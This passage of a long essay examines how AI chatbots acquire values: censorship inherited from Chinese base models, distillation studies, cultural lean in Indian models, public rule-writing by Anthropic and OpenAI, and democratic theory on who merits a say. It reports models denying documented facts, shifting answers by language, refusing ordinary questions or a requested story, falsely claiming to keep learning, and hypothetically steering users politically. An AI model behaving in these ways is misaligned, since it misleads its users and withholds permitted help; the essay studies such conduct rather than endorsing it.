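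DeepSeek may not account for all of this. Malaysia's government has its own one-China policy, so a Malaysian team could have produced a similar answer about Taiwan from an American base model. When NurAI discussed China's human rights record, its only visible sources were two Indonesian newspapers that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media. Zetrix has not released the weights, so the researchers had to question the finished service, where a system prompt or filter could have shaped the answers. To isolate DeepSeek's contribution, someone would have to give a Llama model the same training as NurAI and compare their answers.

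The inheritance is easier to see in a model from ABEJA, a Japanese company that built on Qwen 2.5 and has received grants from Japan's economy ministry. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about Xinjiang, one answer described the model as Alibaba Cloud's work and continued, "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." When they used the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the answer acknowledged Japan's control of them, but when they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the answer called the islands ancient Chinese territory. A Japanese ministry is unlikely to want that answer. The researchers think such answers remain because thorough retraining is expensive and few developers know enough about China to notice what needs correcting.

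### Starting from the weights or learning from the answers

CTGT's study of July 2026 seems to point the other way, since the model it trained on DeepSeek's answers did not repeat DeepSeek's denial of the Uyghur camps. However, CTGT had not adapted DeepSeek's weights, as Zetrix did. It took GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and used DeepSeek V4 Flash as its teacher. The two methods begin in different places:

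adapted model = θ(base model) + Δ(local examples)

distilled model = θ(student) + Δ(teacher's answers)

An adapted model's weights are the base model's weights plus the changes made by further training, so the model starts with every habit stored in the base. Training it on Islamic inheritance law, for example, is unlikely to change its answers about Taiwan.

A distilled model learns only from its teacher's output and does not inherit the teacher's weights. If that output is about share prices, it may contain nothing about Xinjiang for the model to copy.

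In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, explained how the company measured censorship. It wrote 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a Chinese subject with a comparable one from elsewhere. One pair set the Great Leap Forward beside the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. A model that avoided discussing famines in general would treat both alike, so only a difference within the pair counted as Chinese censorship. Four AI judges, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched 96 human scores (a correlation of 0.948). On the core political questions, DeepSeek's gap between the Chinese and other subjects was about 45 points. Each student model's gap stayed within 1 point of its level before training.

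Albergotti pointed out that the study covers only one pair of models and does not establish the cause. Gorlla has said that the training material was about finance and contained nothing politically sensitive in China. There was also little of it; one reader of the post quoted CTGT's paper as listing 220 training prompts. The result should reassure a bank that wants to use DeepSeek to teach its model to price options, but it gives a ministry much less information about training a general-purpose chatbot on a Chinese model's answers to every kind of question.

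Conmy's experiment is closer to the ministry's situation, and its result was quite different. Conmy trained a small, pretrained Llama model on Qwen 3.5's answers to 20,000 general questions, after removing the only four exchanges that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. Conmy then asked 90 questions on which honesty conflicts with the Party's position, and another model counted how many documented facts the answers denied. Llama's answers denied about 1% of the facts before this training and about 35% afterwards. Qwen's own answers denied about 44%.

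A model from a Californian company learned to deny facts about China from material that hardly mentioned China. Conmy does not know how. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic had shown that one model can pass a hidden trait to another through unrelated text. In their best-known example, a model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. But this happened only when both models had the same base, which Llama and Qwen do not. Early follow-up work suggests that Qwen's answers on politics in general may be responsible.

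Conmy's student inherited the denials and CTGT's did not, possibly because Conmy used far more examples on a much wider range of subjects. Another possible reason is that the Llama model had no post-training of its own, so it was learning from Qwen how to answer questions at all, whereas OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS to answer them.

The six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 give CTGT only limited support. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples, and Naseh and colleagues found that they almost never gave R1's censored answers. However, that study counted refusals and stock passages, while Conmy counted false denials. A student model could stop repeating the stock passages and still keep some of the claims behind them. Small amounts of censored material can also undo the advantage of starting from other weights. In Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment, ten censored answers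 were enough to make the model censor 82% of new questions. A national team that uses a foreign model only as a teacher probably runs less risk than one that adopts its weights, but it still has to check the teacher's output.

### Indian models and Indian opinion

Models built on Western ones also inherit values from them. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for Indian users with six global models, including those on which several of the Indian models were built. The Indian models included Sarvam-M, which the company Sarvam built on a model from France's Mistral, and one from the Nanda series that G42 announced.

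The researchers chose 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys on which Indians and Americans had answered differently. For each question, they calculated how far a model leaned toward one public or the other:

lean = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

Sim measures how similar two sets of answer percentages are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The denominator is the distance between Indian and American opinion on that question, which is also the furthest any model can lean toward either side. Scores therefore range from +1, for a model fully on the Indian side, to −1, for a model fully on the American side.

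No model leaned significantly toward India when the researchers asked the questions in the ordinary way. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, further toward American opinion than the Mistral model it was built on. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian barely changed the results. Asking in Hindi made two of the Indian models lean significantly toward India, but only by 7% and 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues also placed the models on a well-known map of national values, based on ten questions from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. With ordinary prompting, every Indian model was farther from India on this map than the United States was.

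An Indian developer may have reason not to want a perfect match. One of the 94 questions asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. About 53% of Indians called it somewhat or very good, while Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. A chatbot that reproduced Indian opinion would recommend military rule about half the time, which would appall many Indians. Part of the mismatch also comes from the model's near certainty, since no large public is that unanimous. Only 63% of Americans chose "very bad".

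Most of the Indian models did no better than their foreign bases on factual questions about Indian customs. On a set of 46 multiple-choice questions, Sarvam-M got 79% right and its Mistral base 81%. Gajendra, a Hindi model built on Llama 2, scored 45%, down from its base's 57%. Only Aryabhatta, built on Google's Gemma, improved on its base, from 50% to 53%. Further training can overwrite some of a model's earlier knowledge, and these developers seem to have improved fluency in Indian languages without adding much knowledge of Indian life.

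The same weakness appeared when people wrote with the models. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 115 Indians to write short pieces about a favourite festival, food and public figure. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Both models' suggestions tended to make the writing more Western or to present Indian customs as exotic. The researchers blame a shortage of text by Indians about their own culture, especially in the pretraining data. A team that builds on an already pretrained model cannot redo that stage.

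Two more recent studies suggest limits to such comparisons. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reframing a question can move a model's score by more than a fifth of the scale but does not change how the models rank. The finding that Sarvam-M is more American than its base is therefore probably more reliable than the 22% figure. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*, surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and found that their answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted what they prioritized in concrete situations. Someone who rates family loyalty highly in a survey may still advise a friend not to lend her brother money. A model could therefore match a nation's survey answers and still give advice that few people there would give.

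### What adaptation can give a country

The most certain benefit of building on a downloaded foreign model is control over the copy. Once Yandex has downloaded Qwen, Alibaba cannot change or withdraw those weights, and Yandex can train them further without asking. A company that rents access to ChatGPT, by contrast, is exposed to OpenAI's next revision. But Yandex's independence lasts only until its copy becomes outdated. It then has to choose between keeping an ageing model and adopting a new one with whatever values the foreign developer has since given it.

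Adaptation can also change a model's values on subjects that the national team chooses to cover in training, as NurAI's answers on homosexuality show. A government may find this useful. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen 2.5, and asked it about abuses in Emirati prisons in Yemen. It related the facts in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and stressed that the Emirati government denied wrongdoing. They also cite chatbots that Indian companies built on DeepSeek in early 2025, which refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. People who use such models may have to deal with the sensitivities of both their own government and the base developer's.

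A country can avoid a foreign base model by paying to pretrain its own. South Korea made independence a condition of its state-backed contest to develop national models, and in January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver's entry for using a component with weights from Qwen. The rule covered only the origin of the weights, so a winning model could still have learned a foreign outlook from its training text. It would be cheaper to tell users which base a model was built on. Colville and colleagues want the European Union to require companies to disclose this, because the licences of many Chinese models allow companies to rebrand them without mentioning their origin.

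A company usually chooses the base model. Zetrix chose DeepSeek and ABEJA chose Qwen, and nothing in Colville and colleagues' account suggests that either company consulted the people who would use its model. Malaysian scholars, officials and engineers helped develop NurAI, but a Malaysian user who disagrees with its answers on gay rights or Taiwan had no part in writing them.

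## What happened when members of the public wrote rules for a model

In 2023, about 1,000 Americans wrote 75 rules for an AI model in a project run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The rules changed the model's answers, though not always in the way the participants probably intended. Anthropic later added one of the rules to a product. OpenAI has since asked people in 19 countries how its models should behave, but its staff decided which of their preferences to adopt.

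### Choosing a thousand Americans

Anthropic's employees had written the constitution the company was then using to train Claude. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) acknowledges that this "highlights the outsized role we as developers play" in choosing a model's values. Anthropic wanted to see what people outside the company would write.

A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. The firm's tools did not allow matching by race, according to Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The team chose Americans partly because several of its members lived in the United States and knew it well. The paper does not mention the location of Anthropic's computers as a reason.

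Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter, many participants were confused and wrote statements unrelated to AI. The filter probably made the sample more interested in AI than the country as a whole. In March 2023, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, and presumably fewer had discussed it with friends or family. The filter also excluded people who had never heard of chatbots but might still be affected by one, for instance if their insurer used it to answer their letters.

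### From 1,127 statements to 75 rules

The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and could add a statement after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They did not discuss the statements with one another, and Huang and colleagues think discussion might have produced more considered views.

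CIP moderated the statements by itself. It removed about three-quarters of them as duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, leaving 275. Some of these decisions involved values. For example, it removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. But many people would want a say in whether a chatbot informs on its users, and models that can send emails could now report them.

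Software then sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. To find statements that both groups liked, the team calculated a score called group-aware consensus:

C(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

where s is a statement and P is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of the group agrees with it. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a rule. About three-quarters of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The team kept statements that scored at least 0.723, so a rule that was equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

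The team set this threshold by counting the ideas in Anthropic's constitution, which had 95. It then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95 ideas, because it worried that training might fail with a text of a very different length.

Three researchers then merged similar statements, so an idea that many people had proposed counted no more than an idea from one person. Anthropic said it was not sure this had been the right decision. The researchers also reworded the statements as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. The finished constitution had 75 rules, while Anthropic's had 58.

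*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the experiment points towards a more democratic way of training models, but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score reduces this danger because the larger group cannot pass a rule that the smaller one dislikes, but it does not protect minorities too small to form their own group.

The score also excludes statements the two groups disagree about. For example, the organisers' opening statements included one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to enter the constitution. The participants therefore gave the model no rule on one of the main disagreements in American politics, and its position had to come from the rest of its training.

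### What the public asked for

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both the public's constitution and the company's own. About half of their ideas overlap. One public rule with no close match in Anthropic's text is to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Another is to give balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation. Compared with Anthropic's rules, the public's more often describe what a chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid. Some of the public's rules are rather odd, such as the one for choosing the response with the least jealousy towards humans.

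The public's 75 rules also never mention people from non-Western or less industrialised societies, apart from general calls for equality and acceptance. Anthropic's constitution had four rules against answers that these people might find harmful or offensive. Respect for non-Western perspectives was one of the organisers' opening statements, but it presumably fell below the threshold. A Nigerian who uses Claude might reasonably prefer the company's rules on this point to the ones the American public chose.

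### Two models that differed only in their rules

Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution, using another model as the grader. The two trained models had the same pretraining text, human ratings, questions, settings and random seeds, so the experiment is better evidence about causes than a comparison of Chinese and American models.

The first models were unusable. When a user typed "hey", one apologised for its previous responses, calling them inappropriate and harmful. The team had given harmlessness too much weight and had to reduce it.

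In the final versions, the public's rules did not measurably reduce the model's ability. The model with the public's rules scored 72.3% on a test of knowledge and language understanding, and the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2% respectively. American raters who talked to both found them about equally helpful. For harmlessness, the raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, by a margin equivalent to choosing it about 53% of the time, which was barely statistically significant.

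The clearest difference was in social bias. The test gives the model a passage and a question that the passage doesn't answer, then checks whether the model answers with a stereotype. For example, if the passage mentions an old man and a young man and the question is which of them could not work his phone, the right answer is that the passage doesn't say. The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, especially disability and physical appearance. The rule on disability may explain part of this.

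Anthropic called the difference in bias clear but small. It trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the gap could be ordinary variation between training runs, although a chance difference would be less likely to appear on all nine dimensions.

On contentious subjects, the public's model often answered when the other model refused. Asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landings happened, while the other said it had no view on such controversial claims. When a user complained about a shopper with twenty items in the quick checkout line, the other model declined to judge. The public's model suggested giving the shopper the benefit of the doubt, which Huang and colleagues describe as reframing the matter positively instead of refusing.

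Some of the questions were designed to bring out differences between the models, so these examples do not show how often the models differ. In one example, the public's model refused to tell a very scary story about death, probably because the participants had voted for a rule favouring the "least scary" response. The other model told the story.

Training can distort what people voted for. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on the public's rules replied that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve". The other model correctly replied that it did not learn from new experiences after training. One of the public's rules favoured the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". The people who voted for it presumably wanted a chatbot that really learned, but training on the rule could only teach the model to talk as if it did.

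The team also compared both models' answers to opinion polls with those of American political groups, from very conservative to very liberal. The public's model was two or three percentage points less similar to every group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, following the public's rules on impartiality. People can hold strong political views and still not want a chatbot to express them, so this mismatch, like that of the Indian models, is not necessarily a failure.

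Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet tested how closely a model trained this way follows each rule. Anthropic also concluded that using the same training questions for both models was probably a mistake, because few of the questions may have been relevant to some of the public's rules. For instance, if hardly any questions involved disability, the grader would have had little chance to apply the rule about it.

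### One rule in a released model

The instructions promised participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They did play a small part. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added a rule on disability from the experiment to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic had already published most of the other rules in May 2023. The company credits the new rule with reducing stereotypes in the models' answers.

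This is a rare case in which a rule in a major commercial model can be traced to members of the public. The participants were selected from residents of the United States, but their rule applied to Claude's users everywhere. Anthropic decided which of the 75 rules to adopt, and the participants had no power to make it accept another.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI also began with Americans, working with CIP in June 2023 on a pilot in which members of the US public ranked the risks of AI (OpenAI Forum, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had led to some changes in the Spec.

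The main exercise came that August. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States. Participants could explain their views in their own language but had to be able to read English, which must have excluded many people in Japan and Mexico.

Each of these participants read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained the ranking, but did not write any rules. An actual answer is easier to judge than an abstract principle. But OpenAI had selected the requests and generated the answers, so participants had little opportunity to raise a subject that OpenAI had not thought of.

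To find out whether people agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches the participants' views. OpenAI warns that many passages in the Spec are open to interpretation, and that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences. The model might therefore have agreed with the participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like, regardless of the Spec.

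Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OpenAI was less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the results, quotes one change that OpenAI adopted. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new wording allows political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party. Both versions forbid manipulating a person or group by exploiting their characteristics, so the change mainly clarified the rule rather than changing its principle.

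OpenAI turned down or postponed two other requests with considerable support. Many participants wanted political content tailored more closely to its audience, but OpenAI thought this would risk large-scale political targeting of individuals. A large share also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already favoured this but put it off until it had better safeguards.

Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Altman defended the decision by saying the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". The survey may have encouraged OpenAI, but the company was inclined to allow erotica before the survey, so the timing is weak evidence that the participants caused the decision.

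OpenAI said the changes it had adopted would appear in the next version of the Spec, which covers its released models. It did not check with the participants that the new wording matched what they had meant. When it announced the changes, it could not yet say whether they would alter ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI looked for preferences shared across the whole group surveyed, so the survey did not give any country its own version. If Kenyans and Dutch people had wanted different answers about religion, the method would not have given each group what it wanted. OpenAI has suggested that later work could produce several sets of default behaviour for people with different values, but so far it has discussed adapting ChatGPT to particular countries mainly with their governments.

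### Answers from more than 70 countries

CIP has gone on to ask many more people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes a continuing project, Global Dialogues, that collects responses from thousands of people in over 70 countries and lets anyone use the data. (The United Nations held a similarly named meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes a forum for governments and organisations, not a survey that produced rules for a model.)

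Global Dialogues asks more generally what people want from AI, so a developer would have to turn the answers into rules before training a model on them, as Anthropic did with the Polis statements. The developer would face the same decisions about what to merge and what to leave out.

In 2025 CIP held a competition for the best uses of the data. The OpenAI Forum hosted an event for it, where one OpenAI researcher moderated the panel and another was among the judges. OpenAI therefore knows about the project, but no developer appears to have announced a released model trained on its results. Developers never agreed to do what the participants asked, so they have no need to overrule them.

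### Who wrote Claude's constitution of 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of rules, including the one it had added on disability, with a long essay that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls itself "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions" and the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith were the lead authors. The author list also includes Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and "several Claude models".

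Anthropic asked some outsiders to comment on Claude's constitution. Willison (2026) counted fifteen external reviewers in the acknowledgements, including a Catholic priest in California and an Irish bishop. *Claude’s new constitution* describes the people consulted as experts and says Anthropic also asked earlier versions of Claude. It says Anthropic expects to seek advice on future versions of the constitution from experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology, but it mentions no survey, vote or panel of ordinary users.

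Anthropic had worked with ideas from the 2023 experiment for more than two years, so some of them may have influenced the new text. But there is no sign that the company asked the public about that text, even though it uses it to train the Claude models it releases. The company seems to have moved from consulting a sample of the public towards consulting invited experts.

The new format may make it harder to restore the public's role. A thousand people can vote on 75 one-line rules in an afternoon, but could hardly do the same with an essay whose parts depend on one another. They could still vote on particular questions, such as when Claude should give its own opinion, and leave the drafting to the authors.

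Anthropic is also free to change the document without consulting anyone. As a modest safeguard, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic promise always to consult its employee Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to announce publicly when it overrides either of them. His proposal would not give users a right to be consulted.

| Exercise | How participants were chosen | Who could overrule them | Did the result reach a released product? |
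|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | US residents who had followed and discussed AI | CIP as moderator, the research team and Anthropic | One rule, in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Residents of 19 countries who could read English | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Some changes to the Model Spec, which covers released models |
| Global Dialogues | People in over 70 countries | Any developer, by not using the answers | No known case |
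| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Experts whom Anthropic invited, with no public process | Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic trains Claude on it |

The two large surveys came closest to selecting people by their use of AI. Anthropic and CIP's 2023 survey required some familiarity with AI, and OpenAI's 2025 survey tried to include people who used it to different degrees. None of these exercises was limited to users of the developer's product or selected people because they lived near a data centre.

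### Being asked and having a say

A sceptic could say that these consultations may have improved the models' rules but gave the public no power. Each company chose whom to ask, what to ask them and which suggestions to adopt. Anthropic added a rule that few people would oppose, and OpenAI clarified a rule it already had. OpenAI also rejected something that many participants wanted but that it considered dangerous.

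People who run these exercises accept part of the criticism. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, warns that "private defaults become global rules" and that people have few practical ways to influence them. Huang and colleagues wrote that they did not want to present their participants' views as the will of the American public. OpenAI listed legitimacy among the limitations of its survey, because people may find it hard to understand and trust an updating process with many automated steps.

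The developers' main reply is that public input is useful even if it isn't binding. In a policy memo on the experiment, Anthropic said that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design. The disability rule is a good example, because it wasn't among the 58 rules Anthropic's staff had written. OpenAI goes further, saying it is investing in methods like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped.

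OpenAI has also explained why it keeps the final decision. Participants judged answers one at a time, without considering what might happen if millions of people made the same request. Someone who approves of one tailored campaign letter might not approve of a model that writes a different one for every voter. OpenAI's reviewers also have to consider whether a model can reliably follow a rule, which participants had no way of knowing.

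This is a good argument for letting the company refuse some proposals, but it doesn't justify OpenAI's larger claim about control. If a developer can reject any proposal, the people who made it are only advisers. A developer could keep a veto for safety and still give them some real power by promising in advance to adopt every rule that passed an agreed threshold unless it published a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI published reasons for not adopting two requests, but it had not promised to accept anything. Anthropic told its participants that it would use their rules to instruct its chatbot, and it kept that promise in a research model.

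A binding promise would also make the survey's design much more important. In the 2023 experiment, participants could not appeal CIP's removal of a statement or the team's choice of threshold.

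## Who is entitled to a say

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves whom to consult about their models' rules. Deciding whom they ought to consult requires a principle that explains why some people are entitled to a say and others aren't. Political philosophers have long argued over the similar question of who should have a vote in a democracy. An imaginary case helps show what their answers would mean for AI.

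Suppose a foreign company trains and runs a chatbot in a data centre outside a town of 20,000 people. The town supplies the electricity and water. Since the data centre opened, electricity has become more expensive and the river has run low in August. The townspeople use the chatbot, but so do 40 million people abroad.

### Living near the machines

The traditional answer is that the people of a place, or their government, decide what happens there. The political philosopher Robert Goodin set out the best case he could find for this view in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024), before rejecting it. That case is that neighbours usually deal with one another more often than with strangers, on more subjects and with larger consequences. Their actions matter to one another, so they have reason to decide some things together. Standing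 rules also save them from negotiating every dispute separately.

Goodin objects that nearness was only ever a rough sign of these dealings. Just before Commodore Perry arrived in Japan, decisions made there affected hardly anyone outside the country. Governments today can seriously affect people on other continents, and Goodin concludes that those people should have votes on the matters that affect them. He would leave truly local matters to local voters.

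The territorial argument works well for the town's river, because all the residents depend on it and water that one farmer takes is unavailable to the next. The argument is weak for the chatbot's answers, because a conversation about divorce with a woman in Lagos has almost no effect on the town beyond the water used to cool the machines. The national government can also regulate services offered to its own residents, but that authority doesn't depend on where the machines are.

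### Everyone a decision affects

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should share in making it. Its classic defence is Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). A democracy cannot choose its first voters by holding a vote, because it would already need voters to do so. Most countries instead use nationality or territory to decide who can vote. Goodin thought these made sense only as signs that people's interests were connected, so it would be better to go by the interests themselves.

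It is hard to say whose interests a decision affects. Suppose a town council must decide whether to give extra water during a drought to a data centre that runs a chatbot used abroad. Farmers lose crops if it agrees, and users abroad get a slower chatbot if it refuses. If only the people actually affected could vote, nobody would know who they were until the vote was over. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Since almost any resource could go to almost anyone, he accepted that the ideal was to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz, 2015, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*).

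Goodin knew that giving everyone a vote was impractical and wanted institutions that came as close to it as possible. Lagerspetz replied that we can't use an ideal without boundaries to decide where boundaries should go. The largest group that can feasibly vote isn't always the next best choice. For example, a developer that can't consult all 40 million users shouldn't necessarily consult the government of the country where most of them live instead.

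One way to make the principle more useful is to vary how much each vote counts. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her interests. The town's share of the total vote would then be

town's share = (20,000 × r) / (20,000 × r + 40,000,000 × u)

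where r is the average resident's stake in the decision and u is the average foreign user's. For a decision about the river, we might set r at 100 and u at 0.01. The town then has 83% of the vote. For a decision about how the chatbot discusses divorce, a resident who uses it has about the same stake as any other user. With r and u both at 1, the town's share is 0.05%, and even if each resident somehow had ten times a foreign user's stake, it would be only 0.5%.

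The numbers are invented, and real stakes would be hard to measure. Goodin warned in 2024 that people would exaggerate their stakes if asked about them. He preferred equal votes for a body that decides many different matters, because a person with little at stake in one decision will probably have more at stake in another. That reasoning doesn't suit a body that writes rules for one chatbot, because a pupil whose school relies on the chatbot would have more at stake in nearly every decision than someone who asks it for recipes.

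Giving a vote to people with no stake can also do harm. Goodin argued in 2007 that such votes would be harmless because they would be more or less random and cancel out. Lagerspetz answered that people often vote from prejudice, or from a wish to control how others live. If the town were deeply religious, its residents might vote for the chatbot to tell gay teenagers abroad that they were sinful. The residents would gain very little, but the answers could hurt the teenagers.

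### Everyone subject to force

A narrower principle gives a say to the people a government coerces. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2008) starts from the value of autonomy, a person's ability to direct her own life to some degree. Force and threats always interfere with autonomy by subjecting one person to another's will. On the democratic view, a government must therefore justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, and they must be able to take part in the decision. Laws that a wise ruler made alone would fail this test, even if everyone had good reason to accept them.

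Abizadeh applied the principle to immigration. Border guards use force against foreigners as well as citizens, so a state that controls its borders owes both groups a justification and a say in the policy. He did not rely on the all-affected principle because a less demanding one was enough for his conclusion.

Abizadeh's principle gives a say to people who are coerced. A chatbot that declines to write an essay doesn't coerce anyone, and a customer who dislikes its answers can usually try another chatbot. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a reply to Abizadeh, would narrow the principle to people whom a state coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. Under either version, ordinary users have no claim to a vote on the chatbot's values.

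Users might have a claim to a say if their government required a welfare office to follow the model's judgements, or blocked every rival chatbot. The government would then owe a say to the people it rules, wherever the machines were. Residents of the town where the data centre is built have a similar claim if officials take a farmer's land for its power line or send police to clear a protest.

Abizadeh took his account of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that manipulation can also subject a person to another's will. A chatbot that secretly steers its users towards one political party might therefore damage their autonomy without force. This goes beyond Abizadeh's argument about borders, but it gives users a particular reason to object to hidden values, because they are freer to disagree with a chatbot that states its politics.

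The two principles may be less opposed than they look. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest in *Enfranchising all subjected* that subjection to law can be treated as one way of being affected. On that reading, coercion gives people an especially strong claim to a say, but people affected in other ways can have weaker claims.

### What the town can claim

The town's burdens come from the data centre, and would be the same if the chatbot were trained to express the opposite values or if the computers were used for weather forecasting. Its residents therefore have a strong claim to a say in whether the company builds there, how much water it takes, what it pays and what it must do with the site when it leaves. They can't claim the right to write the model's values on the same grounds, because changing those values would not reduce the amount of water the data centre uses.

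According to a reader's 2021 notes on Goodin's article, he proposed in 2007 that, since a worldwide vote was impossible, international law should instead compensate people whose interests a decision had affected. Compensation may not be enough, though. A resident with asthma would probably rather have fewer diesel generators than a cheque, and she needs some control over the site to get that.

The residents could reply that the model would not exist without their electricity and water. This is a good reason to pay them properly, perhaps with a share of the profits. But people who supply something useful do not normally gain a right to decide what others make with it. For example, a town that sells water to a paper mill has no right to decide what newspapers print on the mill's paper.

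Conscience gives residents a more serious reason to object. They may not want their river to cool machines that help a dictator find dissidents, even if the project does them no harm, and they should be able to refuse the site for that reason. A refusal would leave users with one fewer possible supplier, which affects them less than having to live under rules the town wrote.

The town might also demand a change in the chatbot's answers as a condition of its consent. It can ask for this in a negotiation without having a right to it, and some requests would be harmless or even admirable, such as a ban on helping to design weapons. But the users are not party to the deal. The company still has to justify the change to them, and the town's wishes are a weak justification for giving them worse answers about divorce, for example.

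### What users abroad can claim

Users have the stronger claim over the model's values because they receive its answers, but it is less obvious that they should have a vote. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), distinguishes a right to have one's interests considered from a right to influence the decision. In an example she borrows from Robert Nozick, four men propose to a woman. Her answer affects all of them deeply, but none should get a vote on it. Organisations can have a similar right to decide. Harvard did not owe the 35,315 applicants it rejected in 2016 a say in its admissions policy, although it did owe them a policy free of racial discrimination.

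A developer could make the same argument about its chatbot. The argument seems right for a small company with one eccentric product, but it becomes less convincing as a model spreads into schools and public offices, where users may not have chosen it and may have no practical alternative.

Voting could also be unfair to some users. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If both countries voted together, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and let the smoke continue. An independent commission that heard both sides and allowed appeals might be fairer. Similarly, if 25 million of the chatbot's users lived in one country, a simple majority vote on how it discusses religion could let that country's users decide for everyone.

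In another chapter of Fung and Gray's collection, Mark Warren argues that a person's say should grow with the effect on her essential interests, meaning her ability to develop her own capacities and govern her own life. Short of a vote, that say could take the form of legal standing, protest, representation by an advocacy group or the ability to leave. A developer could give the pupil's school a formal right to appeal against a rule, and give the person who wants recipes only a feedback button and an easy way to switch.

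Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that countries limited their rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable long before most people could vote. Developers could likewise publish their rules and give reasons for changing them, then let an outside body hear complaints, before anyone works out how to hold an election among 40 million users. Users still wouldn't write the rules, but they would have more say than in the consultations developers have run so far, because they could challenge a decision after the company had made it.

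### A political line the residents never chose

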